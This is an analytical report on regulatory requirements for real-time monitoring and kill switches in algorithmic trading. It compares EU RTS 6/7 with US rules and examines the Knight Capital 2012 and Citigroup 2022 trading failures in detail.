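Rule 15c3-5 does not require monitoring by both the trader and an independent control function, as MiFID II does. Its closest provision requires brokers to have controls and procedures reasonably designed to ensure that "appropriate surveillance personnel" receive immediate reports of executed trades. The rule sets no deadline in seconds and does not require the recipients to be independent of the trader.

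These reports cover less than Article 16 does. An algorithm that sends 10,000 orders and cancels them all before any of them trades produces no execution reports, although it may be badly broken. Reports also arrive for every trade, so a person or program still has to work out which trades look wrong. The SEC lists the requirement among the controls meant to ensure that brokers obey trading rules, so its purpose is closer to that of Article 13, though the information arrives much sooner than Article 13 requires.

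In the SEC market access rule, the duty to monitor in real time comes mainly from the requirement that brokers have "direct and exclusive control" of their risk controls. The SEC takes this to mean that a broker must be able to directly monitor how its controls are operating and adjust them in real time. An outside company may supplement the broker's own monitoring if it is independent of the broker's customers. It may also adjust a control as the broker's agent, but only on the broker's specific instruction each time, so someone at the broker must be available to give it.

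A firm that trades very quickly probably needs some live monitoring for its procedures to be reasonably designed, even without an express duty to watch live trading.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers under the SEC's supervision, gives more detail in *Equity Trading Initiatives* (2015), better known as Regulatory Notice 15-09. The notice says firms must have appropriate policies for reviewing and testing their algorithms, including monitoring them after release. It then suggests more specific practices, drawn largely from FINRA's own examinations and investigations. Adopting all of them would not guarantee that a firm had met its legal obligations.

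FINRA suggests that firms use monitors, alerts and reconciliation to find out quickly when an algorithm is producing unintended results. It specifically recommends real-time monitoring when a firm releases new code, as part of closer scrutiny of the affected account. Under RTS 6, an algorithm that has run without trouble for five years needs the same two watchers as a new one. FINRA's approach focuses on the period when a fault seems most likely, but old software can also fail, especially when something around it changes.

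Two of FINRA's other suggestions would help monitoring staff anywhere. FINRA recommends keeping a basic summary of each strategy, so that supervisors and compliance staff can understand what the algorithm is supposed to do without first reading its code. Without a summary, a risk officer would struggle to recognise "unintended" behaviour or challenge a trader about it. FINRA also wants compliance tools that can detect problems arising from several algorithms together. For example, one of a firm's algorithms may buy the shares that another is selling, which can create a misleading impression of trading activity even if each works correctly. The notice also suggests that firms periodically review whether they have enough qualified surveillance staff, but gives no figures.

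### What trading venues monitor

Trading venues must also monitor these orders in real time, both member by member and in total, under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), known as RTS 7. They must track their own systems' performance too, including how much of their message capacity is in use each second and how many messages they are rejecting. Alerts must again come within five seconds because, as the Commission explains in the preamble, they need to be as close to instantaneous as technically possible to be effective.

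In addition to using alerts, trading venues must limit the number of orders each member can send per second and run their own checks on price, value and volume. They must also be able to suspend a member's or an individual trader's access.

RTS 7 may soon change in the EU and the UK. ESMA has proposed recasting it to deal with new requirements on circuit breakers and digital resilience, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA Final Report on SI notification, the volume cap and transparency calculations* (2025). The FCA plans to move provisions of the UK version into its Handbook, as A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* reports.

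A venue can see how different firms' algorithms interact, which no single firm can. Suppose two firms' algorithms are selling the same share, each in response to the falling price that the other helps to cause. Each firm sees its own algorithm selling at a normal pace, and possibly neither gets an alert, while the venue sees both sets of orders and the falling price. The venue's staff may need to phone both firms and find someone at each who can stop the selling. If instead one faulty algorithm spreads its orders over five venues, each venue may see a modest flow, and only the firm can see the total.

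## Kill switches and orderly shutdown

Article 12 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires a firm to have a kill functionality that can immediately cancel some or all of its unexecuted orders. This allows whoever answers a venue's call about an algorithm that keeps selling to stop it. The requirement covers every venue the firm is connected to, and orders from individual traders, trading desks and clients.

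Cancelling only some orders is harder than cancelling all of them, because the firm must be able to identify the algorithm behind each order and the trader, desk or client responsible for it. When a faulty program has sent 300 of a firm's 4,000 open orders, the firm can cancel just those 300 if its records identify them. Otherwise, it has to cancel all 4,000 or guess where the fault is. A wrong guess can make the problem worse, as one of Knight Capital's attempts to stop its faulty orders did in 2012.

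### Four ways to stop trading

People use "kill switch" loosely for several different acts. Article 12 covers only the first one in this table.

| Act | What it does | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel open orders | Removes orders waiting at the venue | The algorithm, which may send more; completed trades |
| Stop the algorithm | Ends new orders from that program | Orders already at the venue; completed trades |
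| Block the firm at the venue | Makes the venue reject the firm's new orders | Sometimes its open orders; completed trades; its trading elsewhere |
| Close the positions | Sells what the firm bought, or buys back what it sold | Losses already made; the algorithm, if it is still running |

The safest shutdown command blocks new orders first and then cancels the existing ones. If staff cancel orders while the algorithm is still running, it may treat the trades as incomplete and send the orders again. Orders left open after the algorithm stops may trade at outdated prices.

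When CME Group, the US futures exchange operator, closes a firm's connection, the firm's existing orders stay live unless it has enabled automatic cancellation. CME Group's *Support from the CME Global Command Center (GCC)* explains that the firm can still cancel them with the kill switch, through a separate order management tool or by having a registered contact call the exchange. Until it does, those orders can still be filled, so the firm can keep acquiring positions even though it cannot send new orders.

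Closing positions is the only one of the four acts that requires more trading. Shutting down an algorithm does not undo the trades it has already completed. A firm that bought 3 million shares by mistake could push the price down sharply by selling them all at once, so someone has to decide how fast to sell and whether to hedge in the meantime.

### Shutting down without causing disorder

Article 14 requires a firm to have written business continuity arrangements, including a policy on using the kill functionality, staff training and a way to shut down the relevant algorithm or system. The firm must review and test these arrangements every year and be able to shut down without creating disorderly trading conditions.

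The arrangements must also include an alternative way to manage outstanding orders and positions, because the usual tools may have failed too. If a firm's order management system crashes, the firm may need its clearing member's records to find out what positions it holds and another broker to sell them.

RTS 6 does not specify the contents of the usage policy. A good policy would at least name the people who may use the switch, describe the situations that justify it and explain who takes over the positions afterwards. The annual test should cover those steps as well. A firm that only checks whether the switch cancels dummy orders will not discover, for example, that nobody on the night desk is authorised to trade the hedge.

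ESMA says firms should consider retesting after certain changes, including changes to kill switch logic. It also expects a firm that outsources its algorithms to be able to suspend them without the provider's consent or help.

Cancelling orders immediately can conflict with avoiding disorder. In a thinly traded share, one firm may supply most of the buy orders. If it cancels them all, the next large sale could make the price fall sharply. RTS 6 doesn't rank the two duties, but Article 12 only requires the firm to be *able* to cancel at once. The sensible reading is that a firm must always have that option but should withdraw more slowly when that would do less harm. Articles 16 and 17 also mention an "orderly withdrawal" from the market as a possible response.

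### The half-hedged market maker

Suppose a market maker has bought €10 million of shares in Paris and is hedging against a fall in prices by selling €10 million of index futures in Frankfurt. It has sold half of the futures, and its orders to sell the rest are waiting in the Frankfurt order book. Then the Paris algorithm starts buying far too much, and a risk officer cancels all the firm's orders.

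The unwanted buying stops, provided the algorithm stops too. But the Frankfurt orders also disappear, leaving at least €5 million of shares without a hedge. If the market falls 2% before someone replaces those orders, the firm loses €100,000 on that €5 million. It would gain the same amount if the market rose 2%, but a market maker makes its money from the difference between its buying and selling prices and doesn't want to bet on the market's direction.

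Cancelling only the Paris orders would have been better. But if the hedging algorithm had been at fault, selling the same futures over and over, it would have been better to cancel the Frankfurt orders. The risk officer may not know in the first minute which algorithm is broken.

*Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), published by the futures industry trade body FIA, describes a partial solution, in which a kill switch can block orders that increase risk but still allow those that reduce it. This requires data on the firm's whole position. Suppose a firm has sold €5 million of futures in Frankfurt and wants to sell more to hedge shares it holds in Paris. The Frankfurt exchange sees only the futures, so the order looks like added risk. The firm is therefore better placed than either exchange to operate such a switch, as long as its records are right.

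Market makers also need to check which orders and quotes an exchange's kill switch doesn't cancel. According to CME Group's *Kill Switch*, CME's tool cancels day orders and longer-lasting orders but not mass quotes, which are batches of prices that market makers send together. The exchange still accepts a separate command to cancel all quotes, according to CME Group's *Message Impact*, so a market maker's policy for using the switch should include both steps. A Nasdaq options exchange's switch also covered only orders, and the exchange proposed in an SEC filing to extend it to quotes.

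### Who may press the switch, and when

Article 12 doesn't specify who may use the kill functionality. Under Article 16, monitoring staff are expected to start remedial action, so the obvious candidates are the trader and the independent risk officer. FIA also envisages both the trader and the person responsible for risk being able to operate a firm's switch. It recommends that the switch be able to single out individual trading systems, and notes that it may be separate from the trading application. That separation would help if the application froze.

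A firm could require two people to agree before anyone presses the kill switch. This would prevent some mistakes but also cause delay, and the right balance depends on how fast the fault develops.

The earlier algorithm sends 200 orders a second, each worth €10,000, or €120 million of orders a minute. If they all trade and unwinding them costs 0.1%, a minute's delay costs €120,000. Suppose that stopping a healthy algorithm costs €20,000 in lost business, and that one minute of checking would show whether the alert is genuine. If *p* is the probability of a real fault, stopping at once has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × €20,000, while checking first has an expected cost of *p* × €120,000. Stopping at once is cheaper whenever *p* is above one in seven, so above that threshold the risk officer should press the switch even if the alert is probably false.

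If the same algorithm sends one bad order every ten seconds, a minute's delay costs only €60, so the officer should check first unless they are more than 99.7% certain there is a fault. A half-hedged position would make stopping the algorithm by mistake more expensive, which would raise the threshold in both cases.

Staff may not weigh these costs the way the firm would. Someone who stops an algorithm that is working properly causes a visible loss, while someone who waits can say they were investigating. The usage policy could reduce this problem by stating that the firm will not punish reasonable stops that prove unnecessary.

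### Switches outside the firm

Under RTS 7, the European Commission requires trading venues to have their own kill functionality. A venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the member asks because it is technically unable to delete them itself, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, and after the venue or a regulator has suspended the member. Venues must also be able to suspend access at the request of the member, its clearing member or, where the venue's rules allow, the central counterparty. Members must still operate their own kill switches, and venues must set a policy on the use of those switches as a condition of access.

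American exchanges offer similar tools, which are usually optional. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2014) describes the one Nasdaq introduced that year. A firm set a limit on its net exposure from executed trades for each of its identifiers. Nasdaq sent warnings at 50%, 75%, 85%, 90% and 95% of the limit. Once exposure exceeded the limit, the exchange automatically cancelled open orders and blocked new ones. To resume, the firm had to explain why the switch had triggered and why it was safe to trade again.

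Nasdaq's kill switch had some gaps. Desks that shared an identifier also shared a limit, so one desk's mistake could stop the others. An algorithm that flooded the exchange with orders that never traded would not have triggered the switch. Nasdaq also left auction orders in place when its rules barred cancellation, such as during the last ten minutes before the close.

At other exchanges, people outside the trading firm can also activate the kill switch. According to CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch*, risk administrators at both the executing firm and the clearing firm that guarantees its trades can do so. They can block a single session identifier, an execution firm or everything under a clearing firm. FIA says a trader should not be able to override a kill switch that its broker has activated.

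On Cboe's futures exchange, members and clearing firms can use a kill switch to block new orders and can choose whether to cancel existing ones. Only the exchange's trade desk can reset the switch, but Cboe's *Kill Switch Control* notes that the block also ends when the system restarts for the next trading segment. A firm that has not fixed its algorithm by then needs another way to stop it from trading.

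With a related tool, cancel on disconnect, the exchange automatically cancels a firm's orders when it detects that the connection has dropped. FIA says this may be the only mechanical way to remove orders after a major network failure at the firm, because the firm can't reach its other cancellation tools either. CME enables it by default for new identifiers, but the tool doesn't cancel orders that remain valid beyond the day, according to CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect*. FIA wants the tool to be optional because cancelling orders can add risk, as it would for the half-hedged market maker if its Frankfurt connection dropped briefly. RTS 7 requires members to test the function before deploying or substantially updating their trading systems.

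### Automatic or human triggers

The main argument for automatic triggers is that they respond quickly to fast faults. An automatic trigger also works when the person in charge is reluctant to press the switch or cannot reach it. The European Commission already requires one such trigger, the execution throttle.

Exchanges have added automatic options too. In a 2020 filing with the SEC, the NYSE proposed to let firms choose whether a breached limit should produce a warning, block new orders or also cancel existing ones. FX News Group reported in *CME Group to introduce new MQP Session Linking functionality* that CME planned a feature for the second quarter of 2026 that would let options market makers link their sessions, so that a trigger in one would cancel quotes in all of them.

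FIA disagrees. It regards the kill switch as a last resort that should follow a "qualitative decision", and suggests that good pre-trade controls may make it redundant. The second argument is weak because pre-trade controls can be set wrongly or overridden, and a firm then needs a last resort. Merrill Lynch's pre-trade limits were far too high, and a Goldman Sachs employee lifted blocks that were working.

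FIA has a good case for human judgement. An automatic trigger may be unable to distinguish a broken algorithm from a working one that is reacting to surprising news. On a volatile day, several firms could breach their limits at about the same time, and their kill switches would remove orders just when the market was short of them. An automatic trigger also can't deal with a half-hedged position unless someone has planned for that case.

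The case for automation is strongest for narrow stops, such as pausing one algorithm after too many repetitions, because they need to be fast and a false alarm does limited damage. Cancelling all of the firm's orders or closing its positions can do much more harm, so a person should usually make that decision. A person should also decide when to restart.

There is little evidence for testing this division. No regulator, exchange or industry body appears to publish figures on how often firms use their kill switches, how often they were right to do so or how the annual tests turn out. FIA asserts that automated trading controls have proven effective in volatile markets, but gives no counts for kill switches. *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), from the CFTC, the US futures regulator, lists kill switches and cancel on disconnect among the tools the industry has developed, but their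 inclusion does not show how well they work. ESMA expects firms to count how often their pre-trade controls trigger, but its 2026 briefing does not ask them to do the same for kill switches.

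## Knight Capital and the warning emails nobody acted on

Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012, when a faulty program traded for about 45 minutes before staff stopped it. An internal system had been emailing staff about the error for an hour and a half before the market opened, and senior staff saw unwanted positions building up as soon as trading began. The main public source is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

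### How retired code came back into use

Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS router split customers' orders into child orders for exchanges and other venues.

SMARS had once included a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped sending child orders when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where it could still run. In 2005 the firm moved the counting function to an earlier point in SMARS's processing. Knight did not retest the old code after the move, so nobody found out that Power Peg would now keep sending child orders indefinitely if anything started it.

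In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight wrote new SMARS code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker that determined which function the router ran. Setting the flag to "yes" started the new function on servers with the new code, but started Power Peg on any server with the old code.

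Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

*SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*, a blog post on jrvarma.in, calls the missed update to the eighth server perhaps the least serious of three failures. The other two were leaving the unused code in place in 2003 and, worst of all, not retesting it in 2005. This ranking seems fair, because if the counter had still worked, the eighth server would have handled some orders in an outdated way and then stopped.

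### Forty-five minutes of trading

When the market opened at 9:30 a.m. in New York, seven servers processed the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. If a customer wanted 300 shares, Power Peg would buy the 300 and then keep buying, and Knight would own the excess. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

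The faulty code processed only 212 small customer orders. SMARS sent millions of child orders to fill them, which produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. The trades averaged about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up net long about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net short about $3.15 billion in the other 74.

Knight's trading also moved prices. In 37 stocks, it made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Shares in Wizzard Software rose above $14 after closing at $3.50 the night before (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*). The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks (IEEE Spectrum, *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market*), so Knight had to unwind most of the positions itself.

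Knight first put the loss at $440 million, more than its previous quarter's revenue of $289 million, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). Its shares closed down 63% the day after the incident. The firm later put the loss at $461.1 million, according to Wagner. Knight's parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO, the following July.

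One attempted repair made the problem worse. While SMARS was still connected to the market, technology staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers still had Power Peg, and orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes", so the seven servers began to behave like the eighth. The SEC does not say when this happened or how much it added to the loss.

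Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an engineer's critique of the SEC's order, points out that returning to the last working version is an unsurprising response to trouble after an update. It usually makes sense, and it would have worked here if the new code had been at fault. But the old version had been harmless only because no orders carried the flag. To roll back safely, Knight would also have had to remove the flag from incoming orders.

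Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped new orders before anyone knew the cause. It would also have interrupted service to customers, which may be why staff kept looking for the fault. But Knight was losing about $10 million a minute on average. If an unnecessary shutdown would have cost $1 million, and one more minute of checking would have shown whether the fault was real, stopping at once was the better choice if the chance of a real fault exceeded one in eleven. The SEC concluded that the technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

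### The position monitor

Senior staff saw part of the problem as the market opened, when they noticed a large volume of positions in the 33 Account. This account temporarily held several kinds of trades, including those that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of a customer order.

PMON, Knight's main risk monitoring tool, tracked positions after trades had taken place. It depended entirely on people watching it and generated no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure. It did not display account limits, so anyone watching had to remember them to recognise a breach. It also fell behind when trading volumes were high, which made its reports inaccurate on the morning of the incident.

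The 33 Account had a $2 million limit. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so the account probably passed its limit within seconds. SMARS kept trading because Knight had not linked the account to any automatic block on orders. The account also held a mix of positions, so staff could not quickly work out where the unwanted ones were coming from.

The SEC mentions in a footnote that one of Knight's trading groups had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies, based on their profits and losses. The firm hadn't extended this kind of control to the router.

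### Ninety-seven emails

The emails were triggered by a separate batch of orders, which customers had marked for trading before the market opened. At about 8:01 a.m., as SMARS processed these orders, an internal system began sending automatic messages known inside Knight as "BNET rejects", which referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 the system had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight staff.

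Knight had not designed these messages as system alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened or used them to diagnose the fault afterwards. An engineer who searched for recent messages about SMARS would have found the name of the code causing the fault, which might have prevented the failed repair.

The 97 emails alone don't show that Knight's staff were careless, because the SEC doesn't say how many such messages they received on an ordinary morning. The emails would hardly have stood out if staff usually got a hundred harmless ones, but ignoring them is harder to excuse if staff had never seen one before. Kitchen Soap argues that warning signs are easy to pick out after any failure, and that engineers constantly receive alerts they take for normal noise. It also asks whether the SEC's account would read differently with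 one email, or with 10,000. The SEC does not blame the recipients. It says that a procedure for including these messages in Knight's system monitoring could have prevented the losses.

Such a procedure would have needed more than an engineer assigned to read the emails. That engineer would have seen "Power Peg disabled", a reference to a function the firm had not used for nine years. The message could easily have seemed reassuring, since an unused function should be disabled. Only someone who knew that Knight was supposed to have deleted Power Peg, and that the new code used the same flag, would have found it alarming.

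Even if the message had been a plain statement that one SMARS server was still running old code, an engineer with 40 other messages to read might have left it until after 9:30, unaware of any deadline. An engineer who understood the urgency might not have had the authority to take the server out of service, or known whom to ask.

A usable alert therefore needs a recipient with a duty to read it, a meaning the recipient can understand, a priority, and a required response. The position monitor had different strengths from the emails but was also inadequate.

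| What an alert needs | The 97 emails | The position monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | A group of staff who generally did not review them | Senior staff, who were watching |
| Meaning | The right system and the right code, in obscure wording | A growing position, with no clear source |
| Priority | None, since Knight did not treat them as alerts | No alarm, and no limits on the screen |
| Required response | None | None |

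Knight might have done better to send the engineer on duty an alert that one SMARS server had failed to load the new code, with an instruction to take it offline before 9:30. If the engineer did not acknowledge the alert within five minutes, it would have gone to his manager. A single alert with a running count would also have been easier to notice than 97 separate emails about the same fault.

### What the SEC found missing

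Knight checked for erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that executed customers' orders internally. These checks all came before SMARS, and the 212 customer orders that passed through them were normal. The mistake arose afterwards, where Knight had no adequate checks. One control that Knight lacked, according to the SEC, was a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those that entered it.

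Knight had a price limit on SMARS orders, set at 9.5% from the best available price when the customer's order arrived. But the limit did not cover orders received before the open for the opening auction, so it applied to none of the 212 orders. The firm's position limits did not count orders that had not yet traded, and Knight had no firm-wide capital threshold that would automatically block new orders.

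Unlike other groups at Knight, the SMARS team also had no written procedures for developing and installing code. It had no rule for retesting unused code after someone changed it. Staff had no procedure to follow when the incident began.

In 2011, Knight reviewed its controls for compliance with the market access rule. Staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The firm had a smaller warning that October, when a trading desk accidentally used test data to produce live quotes the Monday morning after a weekend disaster-recovery exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added a step to a checklist, but did not consider whether other systems could send bad orders.

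The SEC found that Knight had breached several parts of the market access rule, including the requirement for annual certification by the chief executive. It also found that Knight had broken short-selling rules, because many of its orders were short sales that it had not marked as such and for which it had not arranged to borrow shares. Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The case was the first enforcement action under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so other brokers had much more to fear from a similar accident than from the fine.

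Kitchen Soap argues that standards such as "reasonably designed" depend on the outcome, since the same controls would have counted as adequate the day before. This is partly right, because the SEC's suggestion that a "simple double-check" could have averted the losses benefits from hindsight and does not explain why Knight's engineers trusted their process. But the rule required automatic limits tied to the firm's capital, and Knight had none. An inspector could have found this in July, without knowing about the eighth server.

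### Which RTS 6 duties would have stopped the loss

RTS 6 did not exist in 2012 and would not have applied to Knight's American business. It would cover a similar router in the EU today, because ESMA counts software that splits orders as algorithmic trading. The market access rule already required some of the same protections, so the comparison assumes a firm that complies.

Complying with the duties that apply before launch might not have exposed the fault. Article 11 of RTS 6 requires a person designated by senior management to review any proposed material change to the live trading environment. That reviewer could have approved a sound plan to update eight servers, and the technician could still have missed one. RTS 6 does not expressly require a second person to check the finished installation, a check that the SEC thought could have averted the losses.

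Article 8 requires a firm to set limits, such as on the number of orders and the size of positions, before it deploys an algorithm. These would have helped if Knight had applied them to every order SMARS sent. Limits built into the new code would have done nothing, because the eighth server was not running it. Retesting after the 2005 change could have exposed the broken counter, but a firm might well have tested only the functions it still used.

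Many standard order checks would also have let the orders through once trading began. The average trade was only about 100 shares, far below any sensible limit on value or volume. A 10% price collar would have taken effect only after a stock's price had moved that far, and the SEC reports such moves in only 37 of the 154 stocks.

A cap on messages would have had a better chance of working. Knight traded about 725 million shares on an average day, according to IEEE Spectrum, and SMARS probably handled around a tenth of that. On that estimate, SMARS traded at nearly 50 times its usual rate during the incident, so a cap at ten times the usual rate would have triggered almost immediately. But if the cap rejected only the excess orders, roughly a fifth of the orders would still have gone through.

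The table estimates when other controls, with hypothetical thresholds, would have stopped the trading. The SEC gives no minute-by-minute figures, so the estimates spread the trades and the $460 million loss evenly over 45 minutes and the 212 customer orders. They probably overstate the early losses, since Knight could have sold a small position more cheaply than a large one.

| Control | Trading stops after | Loss by then |
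|---|---|---|
| Running total for each customer order | Each order is complete | Almost none |
| Article 16 alert after 5 seconds; a person stops SMARS a minute later | 65 seconds | $11 million |
| Article 15 throttle at 500 trades per customer order | 72 seconds | $12 million |
| Article 15 block at $200 million of positions | 81 seconds | $14 million |
| Article 16 alert after 5 seconds; a person stops SMARS ten minutes later | About 10 minutes | $103 million |
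| Knight's actual response | About 45 minutes | Over $460 million |

The running total works best because it directly checks for the fault that occurred. Power Peg originally had this control, so a firm should keep it outside the algorithm, where a change to the algorithm's code cannot disable it. ESMA expects firms to have such a check, but Article 15 does not expressly mention one.

The throttle's effect depends heavily on what it counts. Article 15 refers to the number of times a firm has applied a strategy, which is hard to interpret for a router. A limit of 500 trades across all of SMARS would have shut it down constantly in normal business, so each order would need its own count. The outcome is similarly sensitive to the position threshold. A firm of Knight's size might reasonably choose $1 billion instead of $200 million, which would have delayed the block to nearly seven minutes and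 raised the loss to about $69 million.

Even after a successful automatic stop, staff would have had to decide whether to switch SMARS back on. If the designated employee had assumed a false alarm and done so, Power Peg would have started again, and each restart could have cost another $12 million before the throttle triggered.

Article 16 leaves more to people. Its five-second alert would have added little to what Knight's senior staff could already see at the open, and a second watcher from risk management might have been just as puzzled by the 33 Account. The required process for responding to alerts would probably have helped more, if it had instructed staff to disconnect first and investigate afterwards. Without that instruction, they would more plausibly have taken ten minutes to disconnect than one.

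RTS 6 probably would not have required anyone to act on the 97 emails. The alerts in Article 16 concern unanticipated trading and venues' circuit breakers, and a message about disabled code does not clearly fall into either category. Article 3 requires risk and compliance staff to have the skills to follow up on automatic alerts, but Knight did not classify these messages as alerts. A firm could comply with both articles and still rely on someone happening to open the email and recognise the name Power Peg.

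## Citigroup in 2022: monitoring teams that missed the error

Citigroup's London securities firm, Citigroup Global Markets Limited, had two teams monitoring algorithmic orders on 2 May 2022, whereas Knight had nobody whose job was to read its warning emails. That day, a Citigroup trader sent a basket of shares thousands of times larger than he intended. Neither team warned him. He found the mistake himself after about $1.4 billion of unintended sales, and the firm lost $48 million.

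Two UK regulators investigated, and Citigroup settled with both. The FCA supervises how firms behave in the markets, while the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) concentrates on the day of the error, and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) covers four years of weaknesses in the firm's controls.

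### How $58 million became $444 billion

The trader worked on the Delta 1 desk, which sells clients derivatives that track shares or indices and offsets its risk by trading the underlying shares. That morning, a UK bank holiday, the firm received a request to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World Index. The trade would leave Citigroup exposed to a fall in share prices, so the trader set out to hedge part of the risk by selling $58 million of European shares.

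A spreadsheet tool that traders used to build such baskets was unavailable, so at 08:54 he entered the basket directly into PTE, the desk's order management system. PTE had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of index units, and he typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth $7,684.40. The regulators valued the resulting basket at $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

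PTE also had a field that normally showed the basket's total value, using the previous day's closing price from an outside data feed. The feed was down, so PTE used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, which may not look odd on a sale, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but he did not check them.

### The pop-up with 711 warnings

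At 08:56 PTE opened a single window containing 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible. Reading them all meant scrolling through about 40 screens. According to the PRA, 65 of the warnings concerned hard blocks and the rest concerned soft blocks. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings" without scrolling, and he overrode the soft warnings.

The desk had a soft limit of $100 million on the total value of a basket, and a warning that gave the total might have alerted him. But this warning also relied on the missing market data, so it stated only that the total could not be found, and it was at the bottom of the list.

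Most of the other soft warnings concerned orders worth more than $50 million or larger than 30% of a stock's average daily volume. Orders in the intended basket would have averaged about $166,000 per stock, so even one warning about a $50 million order should have looked absurd. The trader could probably have recognised the mistake from the first 18 lines, if he had read them.

He may have had little reason to expect anything useful in the pop-up. In November 2020 another Delta One trade went wrong after the trader closed the same kind of pop-up, and he indicated that traders often saw it because of problems with market data and price limits. The law firm Linklaters suggests in *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design* that the design may have trained traders to click through such warnings.

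Citigroup's internal auditors had also reported in August 2020 that nobody checked whether European traders' overrides of PTE's soft blocks were appropriate. Managers could have found out whether traders were dismissing the window by habit if they had counted the overrides.

Before the orders left PTE, the trader clicked "OK" in one more window, giving final confirmation of the 291 orders that the hard blocks had not stopped. The window showed their total value as about $196 billion, nearly 3,400 times what he meant to sell.

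### What stopped the orders

The confirmed orders went to CitiSmart, Citigroup's algorithmic trading system, which began selling at 08:56:40. The trader had chosen a volume-weighted average price algorithm to sell the shares over the day. The table uses the FCA's breakdown of the 349 orders and adds what the two monitoring teams did.

| What acted on the orders | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks in PTE | 58 | $248 billion |
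| CitiSmart did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| CitiSmart suspended them after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| No block or suspension; free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Desk covering for the usual monitoring team | 0 | $0 |
| Independent monitoring team | 0 | $0 |

The first three rows account for about 94% of the basket's value. They make the controls look slightly more effective than they were, since CitiSmart rejected the seven orders in the second row only because data was missing and markets were closed for the holiday. Some of that $7 billion might have gone through on an ordinary Monday.

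The values also don't quite add up. CitiSmart accepted $189 billion of orders and suspended $163 billion, which leaves $26 billion instead of $24.6 billion. The $1.4 billion difference equals the amount sold, so the FCA may have subtracted completed sales, though it does not say so.

A suspension stopped further sales but did not reverse earlier ones, and 283 of the 284 orders in CitiSmart had partly traded by the time the trader cancelled. Because the algorithm traded slowly, it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion in nearly 14 minutes. If the trader had chosen immediate execution, as a Merrill Lynch trader did by mistake with Tyco shares, people would have had almost no time to intervene.

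Even at this pace, the MSCI index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The fall briefly wiped €300 billion off European shares, according to Bloomberg's *The 15 Minutes on a Citi Trading Desk* (2024). This flash crash prompted ESMA's review of pre-trade controls. The FCA says only that the sales "coincided" with the fall in prices, while the German regulator, BaFin, says the orders caused a market disruption.

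### The covering desk and its 284 alerts

Citigroup's Algorithmic Service Desk normally watched orders from the firm's own traders. It was short of staff, and one post had been vacant for a year despite the firm's efforts to fill it. Its staff were on leave on 2 May. At 08:48, six minutes before the trader entered the basket, the desk handed its monitoring to the Electronic Execution desk. That desk mainly watched orders from outside clients and did not usually deal with suspensions of internal orders.

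Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46, the monitoring screen received 284 alerts, one for each order CitiSmart had accepted, all of them above $25 million. The alerts did not stop any orders, so they were useful only if somebody acted on them. The covering desk did not escalate any of them or mention the suspensions that followed.

The monitoring staff answered clients' questions about the falling market, phoned Citigroup's trading desks and searched newswires for an explanation. They did not learn that the orders behind the fall were Citigroup's own until a senior manager told them, after the trader had cancelled the orders.

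According to the PRA, the screen showed that all 284 alerts came from one desk and one trader, so a single phone call would have dealt with them all. Nobody could have worked through them individually in time to help much.

Citigroup had found problems with the same monitoring tool four years earlier. In May 2018 a client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares to Citigroup from another bank, which required a matching purchase and sale at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders as too large. The Electronic Execution desk saw the rejected purchase and resent part of it, but noticed the rejected sale only after the closing auction. The unmatched purchase pushed up the share price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

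The tool had not linked the two orders or ranked its alerts by value, so staff dealt with the alerts in sequence. Citigroup's review recommended ranking alerts by size and urgency. The firm told the PRA that it would complete the remaining repairs from the incident by early 2019.

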